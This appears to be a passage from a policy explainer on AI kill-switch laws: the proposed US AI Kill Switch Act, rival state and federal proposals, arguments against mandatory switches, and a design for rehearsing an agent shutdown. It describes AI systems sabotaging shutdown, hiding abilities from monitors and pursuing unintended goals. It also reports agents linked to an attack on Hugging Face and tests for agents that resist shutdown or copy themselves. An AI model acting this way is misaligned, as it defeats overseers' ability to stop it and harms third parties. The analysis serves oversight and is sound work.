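It would also have to consider requiring graded measures, such as slowing the model or moving services to an earlier version.

The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

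- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

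Only the entry about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the wording would cover a coding agent that hid one failed test from its monitor. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but that leaves much to the secretary's judgement.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the company would carry out a shutdown order itself. The government would have no means of its own to shut a model down and no direct access to the companies' servers. The company would also preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check that it had, for example by inspecting the site.

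A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a system off for about a week before the department had to respond. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. If a company earned $500 million a year from its system, the $20 million fine would equal about fifteen days' revenue for each day of defiance. If it earned $50 billion a year, the fine would equal about 15 per cent of each day's revenue, which it might be willing to pay for a few weeks. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

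### Applying the bill to June and July

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the bill addresses the problems behind the June order and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't clearly cover either one.

The bill excludes from covered incidents anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July agents were taking part in what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls internal cybersecurity evaluations. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a government lawyer could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the exclusion applied.

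The conditions on availability and revenue create another gap. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as a pre-release model. A model that only its developer's staff can use has no outside customers and no revenue. Even after release, a new model has no revenue from the previous calendar year. If regulators treated each model as a separate system, the newest ones would be exempt until at least the following January.

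In the June case, a person got around a model's safeguards, which counts as a covered incident only if the model's own behaviour also meets one of the definitions. The demonstration was probably also a structured test.

Congress could fix much of this by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment, and by covering models that companies use only internally. The department could change the definitions of covered companies and systems itself, but the bill does not explicitly let it change the definition of an incident.

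Even with those changes, a government order would have come too late to prevent the July theft. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so it could have waited until 4 August to report it, more than three weeks after the theft. An order would be more useful against a company that refused to stop, or one that had missed some of the copies.

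### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave shutdown decisions to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's approach limits political abuse but doesn't address companies' conflict of interest.

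California is considering a state power to order shutdowns. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed officials to study whether the state should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with independent organisations checking regularly that it works.

The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike the federal bill, this would let them act before an incident. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. As in the federal bill, the order would apply immediately, but developers could ask a court to suspend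 it.

The state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the problem. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days state law now allows. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that the limit would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. Companies would also have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training runs and disable agents.

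Independent testers have conflicts of interest too. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. The article suggests that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. All of this needs legislation, which state lawmakers can introduce from 7 December.

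The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design each system so that the person overseeing it can halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of these systems.

The AI Kill Switch Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, but supporters could reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win very large majorities in the next Congress. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

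### The case against mandatory switches

Some critics fear that attackers would use kill switches, an argument NVIDIA makes about switches in chips. The danger is smaller if the company keeps the controls, because the government then has no switch for an attacker to take over. Developers can already cut off their users, so a law letting officials order shutdowns would not create that ability, but it would give criminals a new reason to forge a government order. Officials could sign each order digitally and include a nonce, a one-time code that prevents an old order from being reused. The company could also confirm the order by phoning a number it already had. These checks would not help against an attacker who had stolen the government's signing key or taken over the company's own controls.

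A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The federal bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but does not itself require every service to have a backup.

Switching to another provider may not work on a large scale. Suppose one model handles 40 per cent of all requests, and the providers handling the other 60 per cent could increase their output by 20 per cent. They could take on another 12 per cent of all requests, so 70 per cent of the interrupted requests would go unserved. Hospitals and other essential services would need reserved capacity or a way to work without AI. The June order did less damage than it could have because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

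Mandatory switches would also do little about models that people have already downloaded. Rep. Ted Lieu accepts in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that his bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, but he replies that advanced closed models are already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to start with closed models, but the benefit will shrink if open models become capable of the same attacks. According to California's report, models on independent outside servers are also hard to disable.

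Supporters argue that a reliable switch would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which backs the federal bill. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win more customers. This is plausible for a company that controls its own switch, but customers might be less willing to depend on a model that the government could withdraw at short notice.

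### How to rehearse a stop

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observes that it is easier to write a law authorising a shutdown than to know whether anyone has tested the procedure. A company can test its procedure by running a drill.

Suppose an organisation has a hundred payment agents that exchange messages and can start helper agents. It could rehearse a shutdown on a copy of the system with fake money, but with the real staff, telephones and stop controls. One of the agents should be an ordinary script that ignores stop messages, restarts agents that staff have halted and schedules a payment for midnight. A script suits this role better than an AI model because it does the same thing every time, while a model might recognise the test and behave unusually well.

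The drill could run like this:

1. The organiser starts the fault outside office hours without warning the staff.
2. Staff receive an alarm that could have an innocent explanation. An obvious emergency would test the equipment but not their judgement.
3. The person who normally decides doesn't answer, so a deputy has to.
4. Someone telephones with a forged government order to shut down a different system. Staff have to check it without delaying the real stop.
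5. Staff block the creation of new agents, withdraw the agents' credentials, cut their network access and halt them.
6. The organiser uses the imitation bank's records to check for further activity, and then staff try to restart the service.

Staff need to block new agents before halting the existing ones. If each of the hundred agents starts a helper every ten minutes, ten new agents appear every minute, so a team that halts ten a minute would make no progress.

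Each stage needs its own time limit. Suppose the agents can lose at most $1,000 a minute, $2,000 in payments may already be under way, and the company will accept a loss of $20,000. That leaves 18 minutes, which the company might divide as follows:

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First bad payment | Alarm reaches a person | 5 minutes |
| Decide | Alarm reaches a person | Someone orders the stop | 10 minutes |
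| Stop | Someone orders the stop | Bank receives the last request | 3 minutes |

The company should judge the result by the slowest agent. If 99 agents stop at once and the last carries on all night, the average will look good but the drill has failed. To pass, the company should meet all of these conditions:

- The bank receives no request from any agent or helper after the time limit, including the payment scheduled for midnight.
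- The total loss stays within $20,000.
- Staff reject the forged order.
- The logs survive, and investigators can use them to reconstruct what happened.
- Wages and other urgent payments go out by a backup route.
- Nothing restarts until two authorised people approve.

An outside tester should also check whether agents can resist the shutdown or copy themselves to other servers, as California's report recommends. A developer also needs to rehearse responding to legal orders, including orders that apply only to some users. Such a drill might have shown Anthropic before June that it could not separate its users by nationality.

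A few successful drills are weak evidence that the next shutdown will work. If a company passes twelve monthly drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 passes in a row. Engineers can test the automatic cut-off every night and reach 59 in two months, but a monthly drill for staff would take almost five years. By then the staff and the agents would have changed, so the early results would have little bearing on the current system.
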